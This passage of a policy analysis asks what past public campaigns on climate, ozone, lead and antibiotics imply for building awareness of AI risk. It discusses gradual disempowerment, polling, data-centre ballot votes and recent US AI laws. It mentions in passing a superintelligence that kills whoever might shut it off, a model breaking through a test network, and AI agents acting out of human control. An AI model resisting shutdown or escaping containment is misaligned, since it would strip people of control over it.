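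People can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. After the 2019 London protests, the British public became slightly more divided about activism, but overall support for it did not fall. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radical groups often make moderate ones look more reasonable. Radical groups are more likely to have the opposite effect when they use violence.

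Germany may be an exception. Newspapers there usually covered Fridays for Future's demands, but they wrote about Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime. Hendrik Meyer, who led the research on this coverage, thinks the group's actions had "rather negative outcomes". Success can also provoke a reaction. Valentim and co-authors found that German conservatives turned against the Greens after the party did well.

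Protests may be ignored more often than they provoke backlash. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) studied 14 movements between 2017 and 2022. According to Streyczek, it found that most major protests did not shift opinion, probably because they got too little media coverage.

### Floods, storms and heatwaves

Chance largely decides who experiences extreme weather in a given year. Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (2019) and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events on opinion. The papers are hard to compare, partly because some used weather records and others asked people what they had experienced. People already worried about climate change may be more likely to remember a summer as unusually hot.

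A more recent estimate is also small. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites research that found a major heatwave or dry spell made people 0.5 to 0.8 per cent more likely to express concern about the climate. The fund pays for activism and was arguing that protests have a larger effect.

Sam Rowan found in *Extreme weather and climate policy* (2023) that neither disasters nor temperature shocks led governments to reform climate policy. One possible reason is that a flooded town benefits far more from a flood wall than from its own emission cuts, whose benefits the whole world shares. By contrast, governments had already agreed to negotiate a treaty when the ozone hole appeared, and they could not build anything to protect their citizens from it.

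### Which effects lasted

In 2019 the share of Germans who named the environment as one of the country's most pressing problems rose from about 10 per cent to almost 60 per cent. The enthusiasm did not last. By the autumn of 2021, press coverage of young climate activists had become much more negative, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German climate activists' media image on the decline*. The Green European Journal's *What happened to Germany's climate movement?* describes how many of the pupils who had walked out of school now had rent and jobs to think about.

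Earth Day's influence seems to have lasted longest among people who were of school age in 1970, perhaps because their views were less settled. If the school strikes worked the same way, effects that have not shown up in election results may appear in surveys in the 2030s. Repeating protests may also help. The Climate Emergency Fund cites a study by Valentim in which each additional Fridays for Future protest raised the Greens' local vote share by roughly 0.5 per cent.

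Laws can also outlast the attention around them. Britain's Climate Change Act, which contains the 2050 target, requires governments to set five-year limits on emissions 12 years ahead, and an independent committee monitors progress. The Act still applied after Extinction Rebellion was no longer in the news. But it depends on continued political support. In March 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, disowned the target her own party had passed (Evans, 2025, in *Factcheck*), and the party later planned to scrap it.

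In *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found strong evidence that activism affects public opinion and media coverage, moderate evidence that it affects votes, and only "suggestive" evidence that it affects policy or emissions. In *Going Green* (2018), one of the few attempts to measure emissions directly, John Muñoz, Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule linked more environmental protest in American states to lower carbon dioxide emissions. But protesters choose where to protest, so this comparison lacks the randomness that makes the rain studies persuasive. The Earth Day study measured pollution, but only local air pollutants such as carbon monoxide. Jacobsen's figure of 2,900 tons is estimated from the price of an offset, and the true saving depends on whether the offset projects cut as much carbon as the seller promised.

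## What the record implies for AI risks that build up gradually

Most Americans are worried about AI, but few name it as the country's most important problem. Experts, companies and security officials seem to have shaped the state and federal AI rules of 2025 and 2026 more than public worry did. The earlier cases are a poor guide to AI risks that build up gradually, because there is no agreed way to measure the harm. AI could also reduce the power of consumers and voters, which made awareness matter in the earlier cases.

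### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential catastrophe would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of a single abrupt event. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips and kills anyone who might switch it off. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

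Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals steal people's identities by hacking connected appliances, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate.

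One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The scenario shows how small harms could combine, but it does not show how likely they are to do so.

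Kasirzadeh compares the gradual build-up of AI risks to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. Emissions from cars and power stations can be added up in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but nobody knows how to combine the harm from a fake video with the harm from a lost job. This makes it hard to tell how close a society is to a dangerous threshold, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting such thresholds to later work.

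### How AI could weaken consumers and voters

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in each, and that this could be catastrophic even without a final crash or a machine rebellion. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, governments adopt it to keep up with rival countries, and those that hold back fall behind.

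On this account, institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a product, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, and one with automated security forces could more easily ignore protests. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens.

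The public's influence in the earlier cases came from its power to withhold money or votes. SC Johnson advertised CFC-free sprays because worried customers might have stopped buying. British ministers accepted lead-free petrol with an election approaching, and Swedish farmers asked for a ban on growth promoters because they feared losing consumers' trust. If people had less money to spend and governments had less need of them, the same awareness would achieve less.

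The argument is mostly theoretical. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where a government gets its money. However, Norway also still taxes its citizens heavily. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, public awareness is more useful now than it will be later, because voters still have the power they would need to protect.

Even a successful campaign could make the problem worse. If voters alarmed about job losses won generous state payments, they would be better off, but they would also rely on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

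### Rival drivers in the case of AI

In the earlier cases, public awareness had the most effect when other forces also favored reducing the risk. For AI, many of those forces are weaker or work against it.

Leading general-purpose AI models have no substitute comparable to roll-on deodorant, which could replace aerosol sprays. Customers could choose a model with better safeguards, which would help if the danger is that AI misbehaves. It would do little about gradual disempowerment, because a well-behaved model can replace a worker just as thoroughly. In that case AI is the cheaper substitute for human workers. Falling prices helped solar power displace fossil fuels, but falling AI prices would speed up disempowerment.

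The *number of producers* is more encouraging. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, so governments could regulate AI at the source, as they did with CFCs. But developers in several countries also publish models that anyone can download, and no government can recall those. Accumulative harm also depends on how millions of firms, officials and individuals use AI, and in that respect AI is more like antibiotics or fossil fuels.

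*Profits* are less encouraging. By the 1980s, DuPont earned little from the main CFCs and hoped to sell expensive replacements. AI, however, is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. A large developer might still welcome safety rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, much as refiners with new equipment defended the American lead limits in 1982. But it would have no such reason to support a limit on how much human work AI takes over.

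Governments could follow the ozone layer or children's blood lead from year to year, but gradual disempowerment has no such indicator. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several candidates, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, which would suggest whether people can still understand them. These measure AI's role in society, not harm. Stewart thinks antibiotic resistance offered much better feedback than AI does, since scientists could study it in a laboratory and track individual strains. Even so, the earliest study Stewart found of how common resistant strains were outside hospitals was from 1957, twelve years after Fleming's Nobel lecture.

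Stewart also judges that experts agreed more about resistance in the 1940s than they do about AI now. The evidence on AI is a 2022 survey in which 18 per cent of machine-learning experts said the problem of aligning AI with human intentions was not real or not important. That is a small minority, the survey is old, and there is no equivalent from the 1940s. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026 even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

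Experts can agree that AI is dangerous without agreeing on what to do. Kasirzadeh describes a long-standing split between people who worry about superintelligence and those who worry about harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Ozone scientists, by contrast, could at least name the gases that governments needed to control.

Finally, *national incentives* favoured action on ozone, because the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down for fear that China would gain an advantage. That fear makes more sense as an objection to limits on building powerful models than to limits on some of the accumulative harms. A country that restricts AI surveillance of its own citizens gets most of the benefit itself, unlike a country that cuts its carbon emissions. But a country that kept people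 in jobs AI could do more cheaply might fall behind economically.

### Less time between warning and harm

The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the warning about CFCs. Americans went on burning leaded petrol for seventy years after the deaths of 1924, and a worldwide plan on antibiotic resistance came seventy years after Fleming's lecture. AI is changing much faster. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set.

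If the trend continues, the growth over any period is:

> growth in task length = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

New York's legislature passed its AI safety law in June 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect. Over that period, the formula gives five doublings, or tasks 32 times as long. Over the thirteen years between the CFC warning and the treaty, it gives a factor of more than a trillion, which is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

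Task length measures AI's ability, not the harm it does. Gradual disempowerment depends on how quickly organisations hand work and decisions to AI, and most organisations change more slowly than developers release models. If this handover takes thirty years, the earlier cases are a reasonable guide to how long the public and governments have to respond, but if it takes five, a response as slow as the ozone treaty would come too late. Britain has responded faster, restricting penicillin within two years of Fleming's lecture, but in that case the experts were unanimous and producers had little to lose.

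### Polls, messages and votes

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted slower development. Eighty-six per cent supported independent safety standards even if these delayed progress.

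Democrats and Republicans differ on AI, but apparently less than they do on climate policy. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans hold that view, a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious, a gap of 24 points. On whether the federal government should do more about climate change, the gap is 56 points. If AI does not become a party issue in the same way, laws on it may be more likely to survive a change of government.

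These questions measure concern, not awareness, and provide little information about a gradual loss of influence. The closest figure may come from *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), which found that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier.

Far fewer people name AI as the most important issue than say they are concerned about it. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the November 2026 midterm elections named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy. In an NBC poll before the election, 3 per cent named AI data centres, the large computing facilities that run AI models.

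Few trials have tested messages about AI risk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Immediate harms worried people more, whichever headlines they read. The experiments measured opinions straight after people read a few headlines and did not test whether they would vote differently or use AI less. On climate change, a video about policies won more support for them than a video about the danger did. If AI is similar, further alarm may add few people to the 86 per cent who already want safety standards.

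The clearest evidence of changed votes concerns data centres. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their area. In November 2026, opponents won all but two of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres, most of which proposed bans, pauses or stricter zoning. These ballot figures come from *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026), whose author favours data centres and so had no obvious motive to exaggerate the opponents' success.

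It is harder to tell whether the issue changed who won office. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters and concludes that opposition to them helped Democrats. But Democrats were winning anyway, and most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted Republican. Democrats who featured the issue in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres.

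There is even less evidence that worry changes how people use AI. Only 21 per cent of adults in Labow's survey had used or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but the others might have avoided it out of habit rather than concern.

### What came before the new rules

Five American measures give some idea of what moves AI policy.

| Measure | Timing | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
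| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026, in force January 2027 | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
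| Federal executive order | June 2026 | Voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary safety commitments by companies |

In California, experts had the clearest influence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 after strong lobbying by AI companies, even though polls commissioned by its supporters showed large majorities in favour. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents, and SB 53 followed it closely. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Public support did not prevent the 2024 veto, though it may have kept the issue on the political agenda afterwards.

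New York's legislators introduced their bill before the California governor's experts had reported, so that report cannot explain why they did. The version they passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, and the maximum is now $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Company lobbying probably helps explain those changes.

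Illinois could build on both laws, and it went further by becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). It is less clear who pushed for the audits. The law came before the September 2026 polls, but when concern was already high.

Security officials are the most likely driver of the federal order. In April 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to break through a small test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. Within days of the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls, a national-security power, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Public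 opinion is a less likely trigger, since the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed between March and September. But the administration has refused to release information about the framework, so historians do not yet have internal memos like those that explain Reagan's decision on ozone.

The September accord is harder to interpret. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later he signed voluntary commitments with AI companies. Between those dates, there were warnings about AI agents acting out of human control, and company leaders called for a slowdown. An election was five weeks away when he signed, and 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. The White House may have been anticipating voters' reactions, as Stimson and colleagues would expect. But votes were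 probably not the only motive, because officials continued the effort after the election. In December they announced that six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters.

None of the five measures does much about risks that build up gradually. California's law, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so a million separate job losses would not count.

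### Should campaigners try to raise awareness?

Harrison argues that protests can restrain a technology even when companies and governments have strong reasons to develop it. The main example, besides the CFC bans, where the estimated effect was small, is genetically modified crops. European opinion turned against these crops between 1996 and 1999, although they had caused no disaster, and governments stopped approving new ones. Campaigners spoke less about risk than about injustice and corporate power, and they brought together environmentalists, farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations. Harrison also thinks public pressure strengthens the position of experts already advising governments.

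The campaign against modified crops is a less encouraging comparison for AI than it looks. European shoppers who rejected modified crops could buy ordinary ones, which were an excellent substitute. Harrison says that campaigners overcame powerful corporate lobbies and mentions $140 million that biotechnology companies spent on lobbying, but the companies spent it in the United States, where modified crops became common.

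Stewart draws two cautiously hopeful lessons from Fleming's warning: famous scientists can sometimes persuade the public and policymakers, and governments can sometimes regulate a danger that lies mostly in the future. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, may be the closest equivalent to Fleming. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks, won a Nobel prize the next year, and publicly supported the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Fleming's clearest success came through ministers who asked for his advice, so access to decision-makers may have mattered more than fame. Stewart also warns that success may not last when incentives change, as happened when Britain let farmers feed penicillin to pigs.

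A commenter on Harrison's post objected that AI lacks the scientific consensus that helped the campaign against CFCs, and that AI companies could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The commenter also worried that politicians would respond to the public's loudest concerns and ignore the technical reasons for concern. Harrison replied that oil and biotechnology companies had also lobbied heavily, and agreed that campaigners need scientific support. The original post had acknowledged that the most advanced AI models have no obvious substitute.

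The data-centre votes support the worry that public concern may be misdirected. Voters' main complaint was that data centres might raise electricity prices. A local ban may protect people's bills, but if the company builds in the next county, the ban does nothing about surveillance, unemployment or loss of control. Bans would slow AI only if enough places adopted them. The spray-can boycott was similarly limited because it affected only one use of CFCs.

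Whether the public's concerns about AI are misdirected depends on which risk is real. Someone who expects a decisive catastrophe may see anxiety about jobs and fake videos as a distraction. On Kasirzadeh's account, those harms would contribute to an accumulative catastrophe, so reducing them would also reduce the larger risk. But responses to one harm can worsen another. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own. A government could respond to that fear with more surveillance, which is one of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

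Campaigners' demands should also depend on the risk. If the main danger comes from a few developers' most advanced models, the 1977 ozone clause is a useful precedent, because it created a duty that campaigners could still enforce in court after public interest had faded. The White House accord creates no such duty, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under California's law. If the danger comes from the way millions of people and organisations use AI, rules for developers would not be enough. Campaigners would first need a measure of harm that the public could follow, as blood tests let people track their exposure to lead. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, campaigners would also need to win any lasting protections while governments still depend on their citizens.
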